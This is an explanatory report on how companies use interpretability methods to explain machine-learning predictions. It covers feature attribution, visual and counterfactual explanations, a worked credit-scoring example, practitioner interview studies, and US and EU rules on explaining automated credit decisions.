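# Interpretability Tools in Industry: Visual and Counterfactual Explanations of Model Predictions

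## What it means to explain a model's prediction

Interpretability, in machine learning, is the degree to which people can understand how a model behaves. The subject grew out of the use of models too complicated for anyone to trace how a particular input led to a particular output. Banks use such models to score loan applications, hospitals use them to read scans, and factories use them to predict machine failures. A loan applicant wants to know why the bank refused, and the engineer who built the model wants to know whether it will still work next year. An explanation is an account, for a person like one of these, of why a model produced an output or how it behaves in general. It can be a number for each input, a chart, or a statement of what would have had to be different for the output to change.

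### From features to a decision

A model works on features, which are input variables such as income or age. In a technical specification on explainability, the standards bodies ISO/IEC (2025) define a feature as a measurable property of an object or event and note that an algorithm never refers back to the object itself. If a lender's data have no column for recent promotions at work, an applicant's promotion cannot affect their score. Training sets the model's parameters, its internal numbers, so that its outputs fit past cases. The lender then applies the same parameters to new applicants.

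Many business models are classifiers, meaning that they sort cases into classes such as "approve" and "refuse". A classifier typically computes a probability, which is the model's confidence in a class, and then compares it with a decision threshold, the score at which the output switches from one decision to the other. scikit-learn's *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, a page in the manual of an open-source machine learning library, illustrates this with the weather, where predicting the chance of rain tomorrow is one problem and deciding whether to take an umbrella is another. The library's default threshold is 50%, which, according to scikit-learn's *Post-hoc tuning the cut-off point of decision function*, may not be the best choice for a given task. A lender that loses far more on a bad loan than it earns on a good one has reason to set a higher threshold for approval.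 A refusal therefore depends on both the applicant's score and the lender's threshold.

### A credit model with fixed numbers

Take a lender that computes a score, z, from three features:

z = 0.4 + 0.05 × income (in thousands) − 0.06 × card utilisation (in %) + 0.04 × months since the last missed payment

Card utilisation is the share of the credit limit that the applicant is currently using. The lender turns the score into an approval probability with the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1:

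p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The threshold is 50%, and the lender approves anyone at or above it. Since a z of exactly 0 gives a probability of exactly 50%, the sign of z settles the matter. Here is the arithmetic for one applicant, alongside the lender's average applicant:

| | Applicant | Adds to z | Average applicant | Adds to z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | | 0.4 | | 0.4 |
| Income (thousands) | 30 | 1.5 | 40 | 2.0 |
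| Card utilisation (%) | 60 | −3.6 | 40 | −2.4 |
| Months since missed payment | 20 | 0.8 | 30 | 1.2 |
| **Score z** | | **−0.9** | | **1.2** |
| **Approval probability** | | **29%** | | **77%** |

The lender refuses the applicant and would approve the average one. With the same model and a threshold of 25%, it would approve both.

The numbers are invented, and a real credit model would have many more features, but the structure is realistic. The model is a logistic regression, a standard type of classifier, and its parameters are the constant and the three weights.

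### Transparent and black-box models

The credit model is transparent because anyone with a pocket calculator can retrace how it gets from input to output. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (Hong, Hullman and Bertini, 2020), an interview study of practitioners in industry, classes logistic regression and decision trees (chains of if-then questions) as transparent. Neural networks and ensembles (which pool the outputs of many smaller models) are black-box models, meaning that the steps from input to output are hidden or too complex for a person to follow. Companies use them anyway because they often predict better.

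ISO/IEC distinguish two situations that are both called a "black box". A vendor may keep a model on its own servers and return only outputs, so that users can't see the model even if it is a formula with three terms. Or a company may have every parameter of a neural network and still be unable to follow how it works, because there are millions of them. Access to the code solves the first problem but helps very little with the second.

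Hong and colleagues point out that even a transparent model, such as a linear formula, is hard to understand when it has a great many variables. In *Managing explanations*, a paper from the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) cite research that puts the limit of human understanding at about seven rules. They treat explainability as a matter of degree, so a supervisor who asks whether a bank's model is explainable may well end up with the answer "yes, to a certain extent".

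### "Explainability" and "interpretability"

ISO/IEC acknowledge "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field, and two public bodies use its two main terms, explainability and interpretability, in opposite senses. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues use explainability to mean why a model produced an output, and interpretability to mean how its inner workings arrived there. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses explainability to mean how the system made a decision, and interpretability to mean why it made that decision and what the result means to the user. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues acknowledge the conflict in a footnote.

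Broniatowski (2021), in *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a study published by NIST, illustrates NIST's distinction between explanation and interpretation with a car's "check engine" light. The explanation of the light is that the car's software detected irregular fuel flow, while the interpretation, for the driver, is that it is time to see a mechanic. Broniatowski also quotes the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who uses the terms in a third way. She calls a model "interpretable" if its form is constrained to be useful to someone or consistent with knowledge of the field, and "explainable" if it is a black box with a second model added to explain it.

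The choice of definition affects what a vendor has to deliver. Suppose a bank's contract requires an "explainable" credit model. Under the Financial Stability Institute's definition, the vendor could largely satisfy the requirement by reporting that high card utilisation lowered the applicant's score. Under NIST's definition, the bank could reasonably expect a description of the mechanism, which here means the formula. Anyone who has to meet such a requirement needs to know which definition its drafters meant.

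ISO/IEC use "explainability" as the umbrella term, whereas according to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, most academic literature uses "interpretability". From here on, "interpretability" refers to the whole subject, and an "explanation" is a specific account for a person.

### Why a high test score is not enough

How a black-box model makes its predictions matters even when they are accurate. Developers usually test a model by holding some cases back from training and counting its errors on them. A good result shows that the model works on cases like those, but the model may still rely on patterns that will be absent when a customer uses it.

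In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on chest X-rays from two sources, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They measured its AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The network scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two sources, but 0.815 on X-rays from a third hospital network, in Indiana.

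The likely cause was the hospital where each X-ray was taken. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH ones, and a neural network could identify an image's source from the image alone more than 99.9% of the time. Sorting the X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. The network's score also fell below the combined figure when Zech and colleagues tested it on one hospital at a time, where knowing the hospital doesn't help. It scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images and 0.733 on the NIH's.

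Zech and colleagues then tested the idea by building training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each source. When it was ten times as common at one source as at the other, the model scored higher on data from those two sources, but the gain did not carry over to Indiana. The Indiana figure is rough because that collection had only 39 images with pneumonia, and they could not rule out other differences between the hospitals. Still, a reader who saw only the 0.931 score could not have known that much of it came from recognising the hospital.

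A better test caught the problem, not an explanation. NIST accordingly wants developers to pair accuracy figures with test sets that represent the conditions of expected use. This is good advice, but a company often doesn't yet have data from the places where it will sell a model, and developers can't tell from a lower score alone what caused the drop.

Explanations can help identify what causes a model's predictions, though not always fully. Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise*, studied classifiers that detect dysarthria, a speech disorder, in recordings of fifteen speakers. They found that measures of loudness mattered most to the classifiers, but loudness may reflect the microphone's position as much as the person's speech. After they equalised the volume, a classifier given only the stretches without speech still reached an F1 score, a measure of accuracy, of 0.92 out of 1.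 With so few speakers, the exact score means little. The explanation had helped identify one plausible shortcut, but removing it evidently left others.

### Kinds of explanation

An explanation of a transparent model's prediction can come directly from the model's structure. For a black box, analysts usually compute a post hoc explanation after training, using a method separate from the model. Many of these methods only require feeding inputs to the model and recording its outputs. The separation is convenient, but its weakness is that a method can produce a plausible account of a calculation the model never performed.

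Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computed. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list unfaithful explanations among the known limitations of post hoc methods and add that there is no universally accepted metric for whether an explanation is correct. With a black-box model, there is often no known correct explanation to compare against. The credit model above is transparent for this reason. Post hoc methods also work on transparent models, so anyone can check what a method reports about the refused applicant against the formula.

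Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one prediction, such as this applicant's refusal, while a global explanation covers the model's behaviour across many predictions. The credit model's formula is a complete global explanation. Neither kind can replace the other. An extra 10 thousand of income adds 0.5 to any applicant's z, but it raises the refused applicant from 29% to 40% and the average applicant only from 77% to 85%, because the logistic curve flattens away from 50%. These differences can be much larger in a black-box model. More income might help one applicant a great deal and make no difference to another, so inferring a general rule from one case is risky.

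Three kinds of explanation matter most in this report. The first, feature attribution, shows how much each feature contributed to one prediction, such as how much card utilisation contributed to an applicant's low score. Two common ways to compute these contributions are Shapley values, which come from game theory, and LIME, which fits a simple model around a single case.

A visual explanation shows the model's behaviour as a picture, such as a curve of approval probability against income or a heatmap laid over an X-ray. It can cover one case or thousands, and the viewer has to work out what the pattern means.

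A counterfactual explanation describes one of the smallest changes to the input that would have changed the model's decision. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest this form for laypeople. In their example, a customer learns that the bank would have approved their mortgage if their average debt had been 15% lower.

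## Who in a company needs explanations, and for what

A data scientist builds a model like the lender's, a credit analyst checks whether it makes sense, and a compliance officer looks for legal problems. A loan representative then has to tell the applicant with a 29% approval probability that the application was denied. They may all ask for an explanation, but they want to know different things.

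Hong and colleagues studied these differences by interviewing 22 practitioners at 20 companies, in fields such as banking, healthcare, manufacturing and social media. The interviews averaged 52 minutes. Seventeen of the practitioners called themselves data scientists or machine learning engineers, and the others were two software engineers, two product managers and a user experience researcher. Hong and colleagues recruited them through their own industry contacts and referrals, so the sample isn't representative. Because most interviewees had technical roles, much of the evidence about auditors, physicians and loan staff is second-hand.

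### Builders, breakers and consumers

Hong and colleagues sort the people involved with a model into three roles. Model builders design and test the model and connect it to the company's data. Model breakers look for problems and often aren't machine learning specialists. They include domain experts, such as physicians and credit analysts; product managers, who are responsible for the business goals; and auditors, who check that the model complies with the law. Model consumers make decisions with the model's output. They often work for the same company, for example as loan representatives or as engineers who maintain expensive machinery. One person can have several roles, like the medical doctor in the study who built hospital models himself.

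Builders need breakers because some faults are visible only to people who know the field. The doctor said high accuracy wasn't enough, and that he also had to prevent "catastrophic misclassification", such as failing to treat a critical patient in intensive care. That error lowers accuracy no more than a harmless one does, and it takes a clinician to tell them apart. Another data scientist in healthcare said colleagues in other roles had helped her team notice that some features had coding errors and others had an overwhelming influence.

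The breakers aren't always right, though. A consultant in the study used the word "superstition" for a client's firm but false beliefs about its business. When a model contradicts an expert, somebody still has to find out which is wrong.

### From the first plans to daily use

Interpretability work starts in the planning stage, before there is a model, when builders choose the features. Many of them ask domain experts which features make sense. A data scientist in finance told Hong and colleagues that he asks the business side to describe, in their own words, what drives the outcome, then goes through the available variables with them. In heavily regulated industries, some builders and auditors together write a document explaining what each feature means and why using it poses no legal risk. The choice of features limits every later explanation. A loan representative can tell an applicant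 that their card utilisation was too high, but would struggle to explain an index that combined six account variables.

In the building stage, practitioners study single cases, the influence of features, and the differences between models. For single cases, they usually start with test cases, where the breakers know what the model should do, and by looking for edge cases, where it is likely to go wrong. When it goes wrong, the builder wants to know why. Many interviewees had tried LIME or SHAP, a popular way of computing Shapley values, but were generally uneasy about such methods.

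The data scientist in finance found LIME "highly volatile". His results changed a lot with the features he used and with the seed that sets the program's random draws. If one run attributes the lender's refusal to card utilisation and the next attributes it to income, the representative has nothing reliable to tell the applicant. SHAP gave him consistent results, but he did not go as far as calling that good enough, because SHAP also produces an estimate. His caution makes sense, since a method can return the same wrong answer every time.

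To give colleagues a wider view of a model, builders rank its features by their influence on its decisions and share the ranking. One consultant said that the strongest features are usually obvious. He found the fifth or sixth more interesting because the client might not know about them and might be able to influence them.

A head of machine learning at an internet company went further and built her users' expectations into the model. In a model that used grade averages and scores from the US law school admission test, she could guarantee that a higher grade or score would never count against anyone. The credit formula has the same kind of guarantee for income, because income has a positive weight. Such guarantees hold for every applicant and need no post hoc method. But sometimes the constraint makes the model much less accurate, which suggests that the expectation was wrong or that something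 is odd in the data. She said she lacked good tools for finding out which.

Comparing models was among the most frequent tasks that builders described. They compare models that use different sets of features or training data, and new versions with old ones. Hong and colleagues found no established method or common set of tools for these comparisons.

After deployment, the fault may lie outside the model. One data scientist described the "grueling part" of a launch as working out whether the model or the surrounding data system had caused a problem, and then getting the right people to fix it. Suppose the lender's data feed started sending income in single units instead of thousands. The formula would work as designed but approve almost everyone. An explanation of one approval would show an absurdly large contribution from income, so the engineers would at least know where to look.

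### What loan representatives and physicians ask for

Demand for explanations of single predictions is strongest after deployment, when consumers start working with the model. The head of AI at a bank told Hong and colleagues that when the bank refuses a loan, its representative has to give the customer a reason, which is also a legal requirement in many countries. Representatives also have an interest in granting more loans, the head of AI said, so they look for explanations that show them how to turn a refusal into an approval. A data scientist in finance said that sales representatives are often even more curious about a refusal than the customers are.

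These two requests call for different explanations. The applicant in the credit example was refused mainly because of card utilisation, which lowers this applicant's score more than the average applicant's. Lowering utilisation from 60% to 45% would reverse the refusal, since it would raise z from −0.9 to 0 and the approval probability to 50%. Raising income from 30 thousand to 48 thousand would do the same, but few applicants can arrange that, and the representative needs a change that the customer can make.

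Physicians also want information they can act on. A data scientist who worked on a model for intensive care said that explaining a prediction might not be enough for doctors, who would rather know what they could change about the patient. The doctors told her team that they always looked at five things, and that the prediction had to come with those five. A list of the model's top ten features was of little use to them if they couldn't act on any of the features. Her team needed several discussions with the doctors to decide what the screen should show.

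The lender's model makes the decision, so an applicant who lowers their card utilisation does get the loan. A hospital model only predicts what will happen to the patient. If a fast heart rate raises the predicted risk, a drug that slows the heart will lower the prediction, but it may do nothing about the disease. For this reason, the doctor who built hospital models had hesitated to show explanations. He changed his mind once he saw that clinicians already know a symptom is a consequence of a disease. It is unclear whether he could be as confident about users without medical training.

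An explanation limited to five familiar features can leave out other things the model relied on. Zech and colleagues tested a pneumonia network that relied on which hospital an X-ray came from. An explanation confined to the signs radiologists usually look for would have hidden this.

Several interviewees said that explanations matter most when a person and a model disagree. Without an explanation, the person can't tell whether to reconsider, and learns nothing either way. For engineers who run oil pumps, an alarm is more useful if it also names the likely cause, because stopping a pump costs money and a manager will ask why they did it. Some companies build models mainly for the explanation. A data scientist at a social media company, for example, wanted to know which features of the service brought users back, and cared less about predicting who would return.

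Two interviewees thought that people expect too much from models in this respect. The head of machine learning said she knows exactly which inputs a model uses, but nobody can be sure what a human decision-maker took into account, which could include an applicant's skin colour. This is a fair point about double standards, but the loan representative still has to explain the decision to the customer.

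### Trust between colleagues

Hong and colleagues argue that explanations build trust between the people in a company as well as between a user and a model, the kind of trust researchers usually discuss. They also argue that for many builders, persuading others often comes first.

The data scientist in finance said his models needed approval from internal audit, legal, compliance and fair-lending teams, who had to answer to their own superiors. He gave these teams plots and other material that they could understand and pass on. It took time, but as they grew more comfortable, his team was freer to choose which types of models to use and faced less demanding monitoring. Another interviewee said that colleagues far from the technical work accept a model's limitations more easily once they trust it.

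This kind of trust isn't evidence that the model works well. A few interviewees implied that including an explanation reassures people because it looks like due diligence. A design manager at a software company warned that people tend to go along when everyone around them says the AI works, and then build new systems on top of it. A clear chart that misrepresents the model could persuade the compliance team just as well as an accurate one. The team can't count on the model's builder to notice either, because research that Hong and colleagues cite found that data scientists also trusted interpretability tools too much.

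### Who gets explanations in practice

People in every role want explanations, but *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt et al., 2020) found that developers were the main users of the ones that companies had deployed. Developers used them largely to debug their models, and the people affected by the models saw much less of them.

Two later interview studies suggest that this has changed little. For *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?*, Habiba, Habib and colleagues (2024) interviewed 14 practitioners from 11 companies, nine of them German. Most worked for firms that supply AI to other businesses, and four worked in the car industry. Data scientists in the group used LIME and Shapley values for technical and legal colleagues, but there was no comparable standard method for end users. Explanations for end users varied by project. One practitioner built custom dashboards,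 and others relied on plots, simple rules or meetings.

The complaints follow the same pattern. Ten of the 14 said they struggled to communicate with people without a technical background, seven complained that there was no standard approach, and six found it hard to understand black-box models. Only three mentioned a shortage of resources such as computing power, so for this group, more computing power alone would not solve the main problem.

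Nine of the practitioners in Habiba and colleagues' study named security and privacy when asked about trade-offs, and seven named accuracy. One described a model that detects car insurance fraud. Fraudsters could use a detailed explanation of why the model flagged a claim to write claims that avoid detection, but an honest customer whose claim was flagged has good reason to want that explanation. The lender has a milder version of this problem. A representative who knows that utilisation must fall to 45% can advise the applicant to move debt to a loan that the model doesn't count, even though the applicant would still owe the same amount.

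In *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) studied people who work with text-processing models, such as classifiers for hate speech or insurance claims. They contacted 94 experts and interviewed 15 between December 2023 and September 2024. Their table lists ten interviewees from industry and five from universities, but elsewhere they count nine practitioners. Eight of the 15 had used SHAP, seven had used LIME, and six had used gradient-based methods, which measure how sensitive the output is to each part of the input.

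Eleven of the 15 said that these methods were not sufficient for their purposes. They wanted explanations that were faithful to the model and easy to understand, and they often complained that they couldn't tell how good an explanation was. They had no agreed measures, and human-written explanations to compare against were rare and expensive. Others complained that computation was slow, that software libraries were unmaintained, and that the usual methods were impractical for larger language models. Clients often couldn't understand explanations that made sense to the experts.

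The people in these studies worked in different fields, so a comparison over time can only be rough. The practitioners Dhaini and colleagues interviewed relied on the same two methods that had made practitioners uneasy several years earlier, and most were dissatisfied. The methods are now routine, but the people who use them don't find them much more convincing than before.

### How many firms use explanations

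Interviews can't show how common explanations are, and the best figures on this come from British finance. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports responses from 118 firms, collected with the Financial Conduct Authority. Three quarters of the firms were using AI, and 81% of those used some explanation method. The most popular methods were feature importance, a general ranking of the features, at 72%, and Shapley values, at 64%. More than half of the firms used at least three methods.

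Both leading methods show how much each feature contributes. This helps a builder check a model, but it answers only part of the loan representative's question because it doesn't show what would change the decision. The survey figures also don't show who received the explanations, so a bank where one analyst runs SHAP before each release counts the same as a bank that gives every refused customer a reason.

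The Bank of England also asked how well firms understood their AI. Among those using it or planning to, 46% said they understood it only partially and 34% said they understood it completely. The partial understanding was largely due to models from outside suppliers. This is consistent with the 81%, since a firm may know little about the models it bought and still be able to explain the ones it built.

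UK financial firms have since become more dependent on outside suppliers. The Bank of England and the FCA published a fourth survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), a news report on the results, 196 firms responded and 105 completed the full questionnaire. The share using AI was 86%, though the regulators warned against direct comparisons with earlier years because the respondents and the scope had changed. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the systems that firms considered highly material, meaning the most consequential for the business, up from 35% two years earlier. For 34% of respondents, limited transparency was a major constraint on buying external systems.

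凤凰网财经's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same survey, adds that only 24% of firms said they understood these external systems in depth, and about 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances. A bank can run some post hoc methods on a supplier's model, but its auditors can't ask why the model uses a particular feature if the supplier won't say which features it uses.

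There is less evidence from other countries. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, published by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance in April 2026, describes AI as rapidly becoming a structural part of the financial system. *An eye on AI in financial services*, the law firm Burges Salmon's summary of a global industry survey, lists lack of explainability among the top-ranked risks, along with data protection, bias and unreliability. It also notes that regulators, firms and suppliers differ distinctly on the key risks.

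Firms may accept a risk even when it concerns them. In a June and July 2026 survey of 300 banking executives in 31 countries, 63% said they would consider less transparent AI in return for better performance, according to EconoTimes' *63% of Bank Executives Would Trade AI Transparency for Performance* (2026). The research firm FT Longitude carried out the survey, and SAS and Microsoft, which both sell AI software, sponsored it. The executives said only that they would consider the trade, but the figure suggests that builders who want a simpler model can't assume their executives will support them.

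### Matching explanations to roles

All of these findings come from interviews or self-reports. They show that people in companies want explanations and that many firms produce them, but they can't establish whether explanations lead to better decisions. The doctor in Hong and colleagues' study wanted a way to check this, and to check whether his model had solved the business problem.

It is still sensible to choose an explanation by starting with what people need to know, because one that answers the wrong question is unlikely to help. The questions in the table below come mostly from Hong and colleagues' interviews. The explanation paired with each question is inferred from the cases above, and none of these studies tested the pairings.

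| Role | Question | Explanation that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Data scientist (builder) | Why did the model get this case wrong? Is the new version better than the old one? | Feature attribution for the case; a comparison of both versions on the same data |
| Domain expert (breaker) | Does the model behave as people in the field would expect? | A curve of the output against each feature; test cases with known answers |
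| Product manager (breaker) | Where does the model fail, and how much does that matter to the business? | A global explanation in plain language, with examples of failures |
| Auditor (breaker) | Why does the model use this feature, and is that legal? | A written justification of each feature; a global explanation of its effect |
| Loan representative (consumer) | Why did the bank refuse this customer, and what would turn the refusal into an approval? | Feature attribution for the reason; a counterfactual explanation for the change |
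| Physician (consumer) | What about this patient led to the prediction, and what can I change? | Feature attribution that highlights what a clinician can act on; medical evidence on whether acting on it helps |
| Machine operator (consumer) | What is causing this alarm, and does it justify stopping the machine? | Feature attribution for the alarm, checked against the machine itself |

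## What laws and supervisors require firms to explain

A lender that refuses a loan may have to give two explanations. The applicant can ask for the reason, which calls for a local explanation because it concerns one prediction and a reader without technical training. A banking supervisor can expect evidence that the lender understands its model, which calls for a global explanation of the whole model, along with test results. A lender can easily meet one duty and fail the other. For example, a supervisor would learn a great deal from the model's full formula, but most applicants would learn very little.

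Four sets of rules matter most for credit in the United States and the European Union. Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the US law against discrimination in lending. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's data protection law, and the AI Act is its law on artificial intelligence. SR 26-2 is guidance from US banking agencies on managing model risk. None prescribes a technique such as SHAP, so the last column of the table is an inference from their text.

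| Rule | Who explains, and to whom | What they must explain | Explanation that would fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation B, section 1002.9 | A creditor, to an applicant it refuses | The principal reasons for the refusal | Feature attribution that is faithful to the model |
| GDPR, Article 15 | An organisation that makes automated decisions, to the person concerned, on request | The logic of the decision | A plain account of how the person's data led to the result, with a counterfactual |
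| AI Act, Article 86 | An organisation that uses a high-risk system, to the person affected, on request | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | A plain account of what the model contributed and what the staff decided |
| SR 26-2 (not enforceable) | A bank, to its own reviewers and its supervisor | That the model is sound and performs as intended | Documentation, a global explanation and a comparison with real outcomes |

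### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Under *§ 1002.9 Notifications* of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) Regulation B, a creditor must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. A refusal must normally be in writing. It must either state the specific reasons or tell the applicant that they have 60 days to ask for them. Businesses with revenues above $1 million get written reasons only if they ask.

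A creditor must give the principal reasons and can't simply say that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. If the creditor wrote to the applicant in the credit example, "your approval probability was 29% and we require 50%," the statement would be true but would break the rule.

The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires a creditor's stated reasons to describe accurately the factors it actually scored. The creditor can't leave out a principal factor, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if the applicant wouldn't see how it relates to creditworthiness. But it doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against them, so "length of residence" is enough, without "too short". The lender could therefore write "card utilisation" without telling the applicant that 45% would have been low enough.

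The commentary describes two acceptable ways to pick the reasons. Both report the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average, which can be taken over all applicants or only those who just passed.

The choice of comparison group can change which reason comes first. Against the lender's average applicant, the refused applicant falls short by 1.2 on card utilisation, 0.5 on income and 0.4 on months since the last missed payment, so card utilisation comes first. If the applicants who only just passed had an average income of 40 thousand, utilisation of 55% and 22.5 months since a missed payment, their z would be exactly 0. Against them, the refused applicant would fall short by 0.5 on income, 0.3 on utilisation and 0.1 on missed payments, so income would come first. Both methods comply, but an applicant who is told "income" will probably try different things before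 reapplying than one who is told "card utilisation".

These instructions assume a scorecard, in which each factor earns its own points. A black-box model doesn't assign points this way, so the lender has to estimate each factor's contribution with a post hoc method. The commentary allows any method whose results are substantially similar to those of the two it describes, but the reasons given must still be accurate. If the method is unfaithful, the letter may name a factor that the model barely used. The data scientist who found LIME's results volatile would have had trouble defending a letter based on a single run.

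A lender that combines several systems must track which one led to a refusal. If an applicant passes the model but a credit analyst then refuses them, the reasons the lender gives must come from the analyst's review. A separate law also requires a lender that relies on a purchased credit score to disclose the key factors behind that score, but those factors don't count as reasons for the refusal.

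### The withdrawn circulars on algorithms

The CFPB applied these requirements to complex models in two circulars, which are policy statements addressed to enforcement agencies. In the first, issued in 2022, it took the position that a creditor may not use an algorithm too complex for the creditor to give specific and accurate reasons. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), it told creditors not to rely on the checklist in its sample forms when the listed reasons were not the real ones.

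The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. Its notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), cites compliance burdens and a decision to reduce enforcement to what statutes require. The bureau called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" and said it would continue to review the documents.

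Lenders must give reasons for refusals with or without the circulars. The CFPB itself noted that guidance is generally non-binding, while Regulation B is binding, and the requirement to disclose the actual reasons has no exception for complex models. Lenders that can't explain their refusals no longer have an explicit warning, and the CFPB is less likely to contact them, but applicants can still sue them under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

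### The 2026 change to Regulation B

On 22 April 2026 the CFPB issued a rule, in force from 21 July, that changed other parts of Regulation B. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the bureau removed the "effects test" and stated that the Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability. Such liability covers practices that look neutral but disadvantage a protected group, such as people of one race or sex. The rule also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted lending programmes for disadvantaged groups.

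The CFPB's rule amending Regulation B did not change the duty to give reasons. The National Consumer Law Center's article *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* lists section 1002.9, which contains that duty, among the provisions left unchanged. The centre opposes the rule, so it had no motive to understate its effects.

The rule affects what a lender may have to explain about a model's fairness. Suppose the lender's model refused women more often than men because women had higher card utilisation on average. Under the old commentary, the lender might have had to show that using card utilisation met a legitimate business need, and that no method with a smaller disparity would have served about as well. The model's builders would then have had to measure how much the feature contributed to the gap and test alternatives. Under the new commentary, a neutral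 feature is a problem only if it works as a proxy for a protected characteristic and the lender designed or applied it intending to favour or disadvantage people. Feature attributions don't reveal intentions, so the documents in which builders and auditors justify each feature are better evidence.

Lenders would be unwise to drop the older analysis. The law firm Greenberg Traurig points out in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* that New York and Illinois have their own fair-lending laws, which courts and state agencies have read to allow disparate-impact claims. New York's financial regulator reminded lenders of this on the day the federal rule came out. Courts also need not accept the CFPB's reading of the Act. NCLC notes that disparate-impact claims over mortgages remain available under the Fair Housing Act. The National Fair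 Housing Alliance has asked a federal court to strike down the entire rule.

### Automated decisions in the European Union

European law covers automated decisions in all industries. Article 22 of the GDPR, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues quote, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract or to which the person explicitly consents. In those cases the person can ask for human intervention and contest the decision. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

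In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), decided in February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what the GDPR means by "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result could be enough. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

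This goes well beyond what Regulation B requires lenders to tell a refused applicant. A lender that sent the applicant the equation for z would probably fail the Court's test, even though the equation is complete and correct. A counterfactual explanation, such as "We would have approved you with card utilisation of 45% instead of 60%", is much closer to what the Court described, and Regulation B doesn't require one.

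Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a lender might argue that it doesn't apply when a loan officer makes the final decision. But in an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21, 2023), the Court treated the score itself as the automated decision where the lender relied heavily on it. Article 86 of the AI Act doesn't require the decision to be solely automated. It entitles a person to clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and the main elements of a decision, if the decision rests on the output of a high-risk system and significantly affects them. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing a person's creditworthiness but exempts fraud detection, so if a fraud model flags a customer's insurance claim, the customer may have to rely on the GDPR. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already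 provide the same right.

The Act also requires suppliers of high-risk systems to make the systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output. Otherwise, a bank that buys a credit model would have little information to give its customers.

In the Act as first adopted, the Article 86 right to an explanation and the duties for high-risk uses such as credit scoring applied from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed, in its Digital Omnibus package, to postpone the high-risk duties for these uses to 2 December 2027 at the latest. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so postponing them need not postpone the right to an explanation. But the right depends on a system being high-risk, so it is hard to use before the definition of high-risk applies. Firms should check the dates in the current consolidated text of Article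 113 rather than rely on the original timetable.

### What US banking supervisors expect

Supervisors, by contrast, care about explanations because a bank that misunderstands its credit model can lose money on thousands of loans at once. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) sets out how banks should manage this risk. The Federal Reserve issued it with two other banking agencies on 17 April 2026, replacing the 2011 guidance known as SR 11-7. The agencies expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

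The guidance is not enforceable, and the agencies say banks will face no supervisory criticism for departing from it. The agencies can still act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices. The guidance covers traditional statistical models and most machine learning. It excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence, so banks have to work out their own controls for both.

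Under the guidance, a review of conceptual soundness covers how the builders designed the model, including their assumptions, their choice of data and the tests they ran. For the credit formula, a reviewer could ask why card utilisation has a negative weight and why the builders chose three features rather than ten. Such questions are difficult to answer for a neural network, and the Federal Reserve accepts that "interpretability measures" or comparisons with other models may be more practical for some models. A bank could offer a ranking of features, curves or a simpler model as a benchmark. The guidance does not specify how good any of these has to be.

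Outcomes analysis compares a model's output with what later happened. A lender, for example, would check whether the borrowers it approved repaid their loans as expected. This requires no explanation of the model, and it can catch faults that an explanation would miss. However, the results arrive late and don't reveal causes, and the lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

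The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent of the model's builders and have enough standing to get it changed. The same principles apply to models from outside suppliers. Banks should understand a supplier's design and development data even if the supplier withholds the code. This is hard to do, given how many British firms told the Bank of England that they only partially understood their AI.

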